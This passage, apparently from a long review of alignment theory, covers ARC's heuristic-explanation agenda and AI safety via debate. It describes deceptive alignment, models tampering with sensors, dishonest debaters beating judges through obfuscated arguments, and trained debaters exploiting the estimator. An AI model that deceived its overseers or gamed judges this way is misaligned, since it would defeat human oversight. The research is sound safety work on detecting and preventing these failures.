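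The two sides are closer than they sound. Altair explained that by "experiments" he did not mean every kind of contact with reality, and that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic. He too expects to test his theory once he has one. They still disagree about how long a theorist can safely work before the first test. The history does not settle this, because past successes show that thinking can produce a good theory, but not how a theorist could have recognised a bad one before testing it. Turing's case is also weaker support for Altair than it first appears. Altair presented him as wanting to build better computers, but other commenters recalled that his 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic posed by David Hilbert, and that his practical work came later. If they are right, the best example of useful theory came from someone who was not trying to make it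 useful, so it is little help to alignment researchers, who need their theories to have a practical use.

### Easy problems and central ones

John Wentworth, who develops a mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, made the opposite complaint. In a postmortem of the alignment field, he said that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the central ones. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. On this view, experiments on current models produce plenty of results because researchers choose questions that such experiments can answer. He thought some people could make progress on the central problems, most notably physicists, who tend to see ways to approach a problem when others see none.

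If Wentworth is right, a steady flow of results is poor evidence of progress. But the outsider who later challenged Altair objected that Wentworth's alternative offered no reliable way to tell whether it was working. Physicists may do well partly because theories in physics are hard to invent but comparatively easy to test. When their theories are hard to test, they too can argue for decades about whether a beautiful theory deserves more money. The critic suggested that theory could also draw researchers toward tractable problems instead of important ones, since proofs about toy models look rigorous even when the models omit whatever determines whether the approach is on the right track. He admitted that this was somewhat unfair and that he did not fully endorse it.

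Some readers thought that the objection did not apply to Wentworth's own research. That research rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because the world is organised that way. One reader cited an experiment in which different AI models represented unfamiliar data in similar ways. The critic dismissed it as a table of correlations with no account of the method. He added that pressure, temperature and entropy look like natural concepts if anything does, yet nobody had a correct formal version of any of them for about 99.8% of our species' history. This example does limited damage to the hypothesis, because a concept can be natural and still take a long time to find, but it weakens the practical hope that researchers will find the concepts they expect inside a given AI.

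A better defence is that experiments need concepts too. To find out whether a model is deceiving people, researchers have to know what deception would look like inside it. A component that is active when the model deceives someone might also be active when it processes text about someone else's deception. But this doesn't show that Wentworth's theory is the way to work out what to look for.

New evidence about real systems also settles little unless both sides have agreed beforehand what result would count against their view. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that advanced models probably won't contain a general search process that people could redirect towards a different goal, because search is inefficient compared with rules of thumb. OpenAI then released its o-series models, which solve harder problems by using more computation on each one, and a reader called Shah's argument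 ironic in retrospect. Shah stood by it, saying that a model can benefit from thinking longer without containing an explicit goal that someone could swap for another.

According to a comment on *Agent foundations*, Wentworth once wrote that if theory moved faster than expected and practice moved slower, it could be a warning sign that his theory no longer matched reality. Two years later, according to the same comment, he tried to turn his theory quickly into a practical product and failed. This one failure could be due to bad execution, but it is the kind of evidence he had said to watch for.

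### What a heuristic explanation is

There is a fuller record of how work has progressed at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical agenda developed by Paul Christiano. ARC has published a plan and a forecast, former members have criticised it in public, and some of its methods have now been tested numerically.

ARC works on two related dangers. The first is that an AI may know something important but report only what it expects people to believe. ARC calls the problem of getting the AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The second, which researchers call deceptive alignment, is that an AI may behave well during training because it has worked out that this is in its interest, then stop once it is in use. In both cases the model's outputs look fine, so ARC wants to know why the model produces them.

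A heuristic explanation is an argument, in a formal language, for why a system has some property. It is weaker than a proof because it treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and a third are divisible by 3, so one might guess that 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 are both, which is correct. The same reasoning suggests that 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 are divisible by both 4 and 6, but the true share is 1/12. The guess fails because every number divisible by 4 or by 6 is even. Once someone points this out, the method gives the right answer, because half of even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which suggests that 1/6 of even numbers, or 1/12 of all numbers, are divisible by both.

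Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), but most mathematicians believe there are because of a simple heuristic argument. ARC hopes to build a formal language for such arguments and apply it to neural networks. It does not expect people to understand the resulting explanations, since each might be as long as the network it explains and would be processed only by an algorithm.

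ARC's standard example is a model that predicts what a camera will show. It may predict a smiling face because it infers that a person is standing there and calculates how the light will fall, or because it infers that someone will tamper with the camera. Suppose researchers can explain the model's ordinary predictions in terms of its inferences about people. A program could check whether this explanation also accounts for each new prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would detect when the model made a familiar prediction for a new reason, even if nobody had anticipated that kind of tampering.

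Explanations might also reveal dangers too rare to show up in tests. For example, a detector might report a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a report would be one in 10¹⁸, so testers trying random inputs would need around 10¹⁸ of them to estimate it. Someone who knew the detector's structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million inputs in all, and multiply them. ARC calls this low probability estimation.

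### Three steps and a six-month forecast

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, divides the plan into three steps:

1. formalise heuristic arguments, so that "explanation" has a precise meaning;
2. find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to tell honest predictions from tampering;
3. check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation.

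The post describes formalising explanations, checking them and finding them as very difficult problems. Its author had some intuition for why the first two should be possible, and expected "significant progress over the next six months" on both. He had no simple argument for why anyone should be able to find the explanations, so he named that as the main technical risk. ARC still planned to devote closer to 30% of its research than 70% to finding them, partly because the search would be much easier to discuss once somebody had defined what to search for.

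He argued that the search might be feasible because a program could build the explanation while the network was being trained, and each small change to the network would require no larger a change to the explanation. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, an explanation might need no more than 175 billion of its own. He then gave a counterexample to this simple version. The Game of Life is a grid of cells whose rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. He replied that such a pattern matters only if it often appears by chance. In that case, a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation should find it. He considered this plausible but had no proof.

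The post also raised the suspicion that ARC was hiding the whole difficulty of alignment in the phrase "finding explanations". Its author answered that a well-defined search problem would be progress even if nobody could solve it, since much of alignment is hard because people can't define what they want. That is a fair account of how theory can advance without reaching its goal, but the search would be well defined only if ARC formalised explanations, which was one of the two steps the forecast covered.

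The post did not say what would count as significant progress, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but later accounts suggest it was too optimistic. In 2023, ARC did formal work on the properties that a system for judging heuristic arguments should have. One of its researchers later thought ARC had put too much effort into such specific versions of the idea. A theorist who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 reported that attempts to build the formal language had not got very far, and that ARC had made the project a lower priority without giving up on it. The work on checking explanations was also unfinished. More than two years after the forecast, false alarms in anomaly detection were still among the problems that worried ARC's researchers most.

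*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives what may be the best explanation for the overconfidence. ARC wrote that before 2025 it "had no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress" or to decide that a method was good enough. A team without such a benchmark can sincerely expect to make significant progress and later be unable to tell whether it did.

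### The critic who left

The theorist who left in January 2025 published a long critique with ARC's support. He gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success, while he understood that his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. He admitted that his figure might sound overconfident, but said that if he raised it out of caution, the stakes would oblige him to return to ARC. He therefore based it on his own reading of the arguments, without allowing for the possibility that he had misread them.

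He may well have misread ARC's plans. Soon after joining, he had volunteered to explain them to the public, but he never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who knew the agenda best. He kept postponing the articles and thought this was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its plans.

Some of his doubts concerned the mathematics. ARC relies on its no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. When ARC's researchers tested the principle on famous theorems and conjectures, they could usually find such an explanation, but they could not find one for the Hadamard conjecture, which is fairly simple to state and which mathematicians overwhelmingly believe. This more or less committed ARC to the view that the conjecture is either false or has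 a simple explanation that nobody has found.

He was more worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the deeper causes lie in American politics. Anyone explaining the model has to take such facts as given. But if they also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they haven't explained what ARC wanted to explain.

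At the time, ARC chose not to draw a sharp line. The program that searched for explanations would be limited to a set percentage of the computation used to train the model, and a scoring rule would direct that computation to whatever mattered most. The former employee thought that nobody knew how to write the rule. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. But a program rewarded for finding such connections might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model has not learned, and never reach the reasoning that hides a deception.

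One remedy would be to reward only explanations of what the model itself understands. He doubted that this had a clear meaning, especially for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which did things like pick out the second-largest number in a list. Another was to start with a trusted but very slow program that could recognise a catastrophic action, and work backwards to the parts of the model that made such actions likely or unlikely, but ARC had no method for doing this. He compared the effort to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

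Most of these objections are reasons to think the plan is very hard, and he presented them that way. He had no proof that it must fail. He described a programme close to a stall, in the sense used earlier, and he had good evidence for this because he had spent over a year watching the people who knew it best fail to make progress on the central problem. He also said what would change his mind. If ARC produced one method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, he would be extremely impressed and have some hope that it might extend to realistic models.

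An ARC researcher, speaking for himself, replied that the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal rather than the whole plan. That goal was a formal framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought achieving this would very probably be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's inner workings would be. The critic answered that even this goal required a way to handle facts that the network had simply absorbed from its data, and asked for an example of a worthwhile application that did not need one. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question. He still thought it easier to settle first what an explanation was, because that would make the question about data more concrete. But he had moved towards the critic's view, and now thought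 it worthwhile to work on both in parallel to some extent.

The intermediate goal is easier to judge than the full plan, and reaching it would give other researchers something to use if the plan fails. But "useful for something" is a low standard, and a programme could meet it without getting any closer to detecting deception. The researcher seemed aware of this, writing that ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points on which the agenda depended and test them.

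### A critic who partly changed his mind

Another critic had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial. He compared its agenda to Stephen Wolfram's project of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells. He argued that both put a favourite idea at the root of an impressive diagram without strong evidence that it belongs there. An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations.

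The critic later published a partial retraction. He had believed that logic and statistics were unrelated and that ARC was trying to merge them into one system. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that the no-coincidence principle connects them. For example, a circuit (a network of simple logical switches) might accept a very large number of inputs and give a five-digit binary output. If it behaved like a random function, it would almost certainly output 00000 for some input. If it never does, the principle implies that something in its structure must explain why.

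A circuit might have a surprising property for a logical reason. For instance, it might set its last output digit to 1 whenever some mathematical statement is true, and the statement is true. The reason might also be partly chance. If the last digit depends on only three input digits, there are eight cases, and a random rule would give 1 in all eight with a probability of 1 in 256, which is small but not astronomically small. A full account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both kinds of reason, so it makes sense to look for a language that can express both.

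He had come to think the question was a good one, but was not confident that ARC would answer it. He expected difficulties from logic and cryptography to defeat any fully general version of the principle, and wrote that ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that its approach was productive. After three months inside the centre, some of them spent trying to make the best case for its ideas, he had still missed a basic part of the argument. An outsider's failure to see the point of a theory may therefore be weak evidence against it, although a centre that can't explain its main idea to a sympathetic mathematician on its own staff also has a problem.

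ARC has since stated a version of the principle precisely enough for others to work on. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a class of neural networks with nearly independent outputs as a promising setting for studying it.

### Competing with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run many random inputs through it and take the mean. In 2025 ARC set itself the benchmark of beating this method by analysing the network's structure. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments in which methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

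ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network and ε the error that one is willing to tolerate. Someone who samples would run 1/ε² random inputs, and the expected squared error of their average would be ε² times the variance of M's outputs. In its first version, the principle claims that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, from which an estimator G can do at least as well in about the same time:

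(G − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M

ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of assuming that the cases it has tried are typical. Suppose a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. Someone who samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its answer only for those hundred inputs until it could explain why the network always outputs 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so this part of the principle still depends on its researchers' judgement.

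In the first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring good estimates on average over random contexts. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something general about the network.

Even then, the principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. A further version requires a program to find it in about the time needed to train the network. The risk that ARC identified in 2022 therefore remains, but it now concerns a statement that researchers can try to prove for one kind of network at a time.

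The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with problems that involved no training. One was to estimate the probability that a random point in a high-dimensional space lies on the positive side of every direction in a randomly chosen set. ARC reported a mechanistic algorithm that was competitive with sampling on this problem, and extended it to random logical formulas and certain random matrices. ARC later described these methods as relatively general tools for problems that can be written as expectations of random products.

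Neural networks came next, in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple layered networks, before training has changed their random initial settings. The method starts with statistics describing the inputs, such as averages, variances and more complicated correlations, and works out how each layer will transform them from the network's settings, without running the network. For a network with layers n units wide and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², whereas ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² over a certain range of ε. The saving grows with the network's width.

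In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare outputs. Sampling N times reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with an error of under 30%.

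The Alignment Research Center (ARC) openly reports the limits of its method. Its algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for the hardware. They also perform worse on deeper networks. ARC used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but did not beat ordinary training. Most importantly, the method relies on the network's parameters being random, and they are no longer random after training.

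ARC compares the result to the first part of a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for the first case. The second part shows that whenever the claim holds for one case, it holds for the next. Here, the first case is the random network that training starts from, and each training step produces the next case. ARC hopes to update its explanation at every step, which it expects to be much harder than its work so far. The comparison is apt, but the first part of an induction is usually the easy part, and on its own it proves the claim only for the first case.

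The benchmark seems to have helped. ARC had published the general idea behind its algorithm in 2022, and says it found the details that made the algorithm accurate only because it had decided to compete with sampling. But Wentworth's complaint now applies to ARC as well. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no hidden knowledge, and estimating its average output is very different from the camera example. An ARC researcher answered that people who study trained networks often explain part of a behaviour, find the rest messy and complicated, and can't tell whether it contains the important part. If researchers first had a solid understanding of random networks, they could follow what training adds to them. This is a good reason to start with random networks, provided that the methods still work after the first steps of training.

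### Answers that could turn out to be wrong

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the former employee's critique. The year before, ARC had expected to accept some facts about a model's reasoning without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The researcher agreed that this had been dangerous, since someone could then accept the model's honesty without explanation too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a system that consists only of computation. Given a chess-playing model and a particular opponent, ARC's methods should predict how much losing a queen reduces the model's chance of winning more accurately than playing out a number of games would.

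He also thought that ARC no longer needed a rule for dividing up the explanation budget. The explanation would describe the network's learned structure as a whole, and the estimator would handle the endless unimportant details by computing for longer. ARC must still choose which facts about the outside world to include. Its idea is to learn roughly the facts that the model learned, preferring simple ones. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The statement that a model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler to derive it from.

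The researcher acknowledged that these answers make the early steps of the agenda look more ambitious than the answers they replace did. He also thought they were easier to prove wrong, which he welcomed as a way of "succeeding or failing faster". The critic did not judge the reply, saying he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

ARC has also invited outsiders to beat its algorithms. In 2026, it and the company AIcrowd launched a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method, including with help from language models. The best entries in the warm-up round appeared to be variants of ARC's own algorithm, combined with small trained networks that refined its estimates. For the next round, with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers increased the networks' depth from 8 hidden layers to 32, a depth at which ARC's methods do poorly. They planned to offer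 at least $100,000 in the round after that.

One contestant said that he would be more motivated by trained networks, and asked what ARC was basing its bet on that it could get from random networks to trained ones. An ARC researcher cited examples in which the matching sampling principle appears to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning. He called the choice of research direction a judgement call. Another ARC researcher wrote that good algorithms for random networks probably exist, and that few people have looked for them. He added that if they do not exist, "we want to learn sooner and give up on the project".

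## How can theory show that an approach will not work?

Theorists can sometimes show that an approach will fail before anyone builds it, if its supporters have made a claim precise enough to refute. The best-documented case in alignment is AI safety via debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 its inventors proved what debate could achieve under ideal conditions. In 2020 one of them helped show that this guarantee did not hold under more realistic conditions. Since 2025 another has helped recover part of it by changing the rules of the debate.

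### Debate between unlimited opponents

People can train an AI system by rewarding good answers only if they can recognise a good answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

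Suppose two systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday, and a judge decides between them. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Debaters who play well will take the judge straight to the deciding point, so she doesn't have to think of passports herself or compare every detail of the two places.

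The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They thought only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting. But they could use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to prove what would follow if both sides played perfectly.

In this theory, an algorithm counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with such an algorithm. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can also solve problems in the class NP, such as large sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters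 and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

The proof uses a known theorem that every PSPACE question can take the form of a game:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

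Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, and the x's are the statements of the two debaters, Alice and Bob. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second statement, and so on until the judge says yes. This is a winning strategy for Alice, so with perfect play she wins exactly when the answer is yes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a huge question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without seeing the others, of which there are more than 10³⁰.

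Such a judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice writes down every step of a circuit's computation and Bob points to one faulty step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the step's two inputs and the output Alice claimed for it. For a circuit with about a million components, this comes to 23 bits. The paper proves that, for essentially everything debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

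In both examples, Bob has to know where the lie is. Irving and colleagues could assume this because they allowed their debaters unlimited computing power. They described the results as analogies only and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one small experiment, two programs competed to reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. They left debates in ordinary language for later work.

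### Loopholes in human debates

*Debate update* reports that by 2020 Barnes and Christiano had tried the game with people in all the roles. One side argued for the right answer to a physics problem and the other for a wrong one. Many of the judges recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debated problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

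The team repeatedly changed the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. At first, these debaters could steer the conversation away from the weak parts of their argument. The team therefore made each side state a set of definite claims, and the debate continued on one of them. A dishonest debater could then make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the team also let the debaters argue about which answer the claims supported.

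Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. A dishonest debater could say something vague early on and later choose whichever meaning suited him. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement, and the copy would not know how the debate had gone since. The team could not copy people, so one of its solutions was to bring in the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the debater had kept his meaning open, the teammate might contradict him.

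Some debaters could also return to the same question forever, so the team deducted a small part of their score for choosing the next topic. When debaters gave probabilities, counting wins rewarded overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who calls it 99.99% likely will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The team therefore stopped counting wins and scored the accuracy of the probabilities, with a rule that heavily penalises misplaced certainty.

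### A flaw that neither side can find

One problem remained unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that contained a fatal error, without either side knowing where it was. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the faulty one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debaters have to say whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. The honest debater runs a primality test and defends it with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never makes a mistake. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that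 RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. He chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, his two claims are equally likely to be the false one.

The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but to identify it she would have to know something about where a factor lies. If she could do this reliably in every round, she could factor RSA-2048 by repeated halving. The debate about counting primes had the same structure, and Bob won it only because he had unlimited computing power. The dishonest debater can also copy her complaint by saying that he doesn't know which step of her proof is wrong, but that one of them must be.

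The judge could check steps at random, but this rarely helps. If one of 1,000 steps is false, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it, and she would need 950 checks for a 95% chance. Passing ten checks is almost no evidence that an argument is sound, because an argument with one false step would pass 99% of the time. If 100 of the steps were false, about 30 checks would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random checking is therefore safe only if it takes many errors to make the argument's conclusion false.

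Barnes and Christiano also showed how to build such an argument for any false statement F in formal logic. The arguer picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because "A implies F" is false if A is true. The arguer then splits each claim in the same way, using another statement that is about 50% likely to be true, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any particular one has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

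They did not think the RSA example would defeat a real debate. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a primality proof, so failing to find a mistake means less when finding one would require factoring. The physics problems worried them more, because honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. An honest argument could also be long and depend on every step. In each of two examples, they had written out less than half the argument and already had around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

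### What the 2020 result ruled out

Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that if a system knew something for reasons too long to write out in terms a person could understand, debaters could unpack just enough of those reasons to justify trusting the rest. Their cross-examination rule had extended the theoretical guarantee from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

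They now thought that if debaters were limited to polynomial time, a judge could trust only conclusions in a class called MA (Merlin–Arthur). For problems in this class, a powerful but untrustworthy adviser can write a proof of polynomial length, and a checker with ordinary computing power and some random numbers can verify it with little chance of error. The limit arises because the judge can no longer rely on anyone to find the flaw in an argument too large to write down. The debaters therefore have to write out the whole argument for checking, and in polynomial time they can write only a polynomial number of steps.

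This matters outside complexity theory because experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may be rightly 90% confident that one way of setting up a new one will work. She might need an enormous argument to justify that confidence in small steps that anyone could check. The argument might look nothing like her own thinking, and she might not be able to find a mistake in it herself.

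Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" on debate and on iterated amplification, a related method that breaks questions into smaller ones. They still thought debate might let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training or could hold despite a few errors. But they believed many important decisions have no justification of either kind. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without requiring it to produce an argument. Christiano's later programme at the Alignment Research Center also aimed to get models to report what they have learned.

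A reader proposed having both sides write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other. The researcher who replied said that this would work and was close to how they would actually run a debate, which suggests they had not given up on the method. In the terms used earlier, the team had refuted one hope for debate and stalled in the search for a replacement.

The mathematical part of the evidence was sound but not very new, since Irving and others had pointed out years before that perfect play might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people could often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and make it look like honest argument. As far as they could tell, people could do this for every physics question they were studying. But they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether those experts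 could find the flaws.

### Estimating errors without locating them

The first way around the problem was to have both sides write out their full arguments, instead of dividing the arguments into branches and debating only one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol of this kind in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. The drawback is that a system that had written a large program would have to document why every part of it worked. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, discussed how to extend this model and how obfuscation would affect the extensions.

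Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to branching arguments but gave Bob a different job. He no longer has to find Alice's mistake. A round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into a small number of subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
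3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. This subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one directly.

Bob's estimates for the subclaims must also agree with his earlier estimate for the claim they support. If they disagree in the direction Alice predicted, she takes points from him, and if she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points. More points are at stake each round, so a debater who is caught late still loses whatever he gained from earlier lies.

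Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can call each one 90% likely and add that they can't all be true. To gain much, Alice has to find the false one, where his estimate is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about one. Alice's inability to locate the flaw did not matter in the old game, but in this one it makes her lose the debate.

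The general proof shows that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. It starts with a Bob who treats every possibility as equally likely, and corrects his estimates whenever Alice could exploit them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a limited number of corrections is enough, so the final Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so the proof establishes that a good Bob exists but training would still have to find him. The computing power he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

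In its corrected form, the theorem compares the scores Alice can expect. Let d be the number of times the argument divides, and let ρ measure how fragile it is:

honest Alice's score ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's score ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first line holds for nearly all questions and against any Bob, but the second holds only on average and against a suitable Bob, who can make η as small as he likes by computing more. An Alice who is wrong on a fifth of the questions can therefore earn at most slightly more than four-fifths of the honest score. If Bob has time to adapt to each version of Alice, training should favour correct answers.

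An honest Alice can rely on this only if she knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. Stability means that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the main claim is off by at most ρε. The 2025 preprint applied the ε limit to each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version applies the limit to each subclaim's overall probability.

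Stability matters because, under the new rules, an honest Alice with a fragile argument does badly, as does a dishonest Alice with a hidden flaw. Suppose that Alice is honest and all ten of her subclaims are true, but the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give the same estimates as before, a 90% chance that each subclaim is true and no chance that all of them are. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice cannot gain much by challenging him.

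### Did the new protocol solve the old problem?

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the work to other alignment researchers and acknowledged that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments. Elizabeth Barnes, who had reported the original problem, replied that the technical work had really impressed her, but that she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

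Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why. He suggested that Barnes might have understood all along that the problem was about completeness, meaning that honest debaters sometimes fail to win, and that most other people who knew of the problem should change their views significantly. Barnes agreed that she had understood it that way. In her 2020 post, she had asked how to tell some honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled without answering that question by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her post.

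She seems to be right on this point, and the ten-subclaim example shows why. A proof that a primality test works is fragile in the same way, because one false step ruins it. It differs from the dishonest argument about factors because the debaters understand the mathematics and would quickly spot a false lemma. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect this difference, but prover-estimator debate does not try to do so.

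But she also raised doubts about her own evidence. She thought it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, her recipe for obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proved that a stable argument is always possible when there is enough independent evidence for each basic claim. But their protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and if it is not, this way of stabilizing arguments is no longer safe.

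Irving agreed with Barnes and then discussed the lack of experiments. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscation, so few people had looked at it in detail. Barnes wanted better-trained judges who engaged deeply with the arguments, and wanted debate to be evaluated by whether it produced the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

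Other readers questioned implicit assumptions in the mathematics. One asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving answered that the two were meant to be the same model or very similar ones, and that the guarantee would not hold if Alice were much stronger than Bob. Another reader suggested that if judges always found cheerful claims probable, Alice could exploit this through her choice of words. Irving called systematic human error a big issue that needed more work. He mentioned that organisations planned to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, where people would be tempted to believe that a new safety scheme works.

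In the first attempt to train such debaters, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in the two roles. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that honesty is rewarded when Bob responds well but does not show that ordinary training will produce such a Bob. One experiment cannot show whether the game or this training method was at fault. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that following the protocol exactly might be too restrictive, and the paper recommends training Bob several times for each update to Alice.

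### A limit on a whole class of protocols

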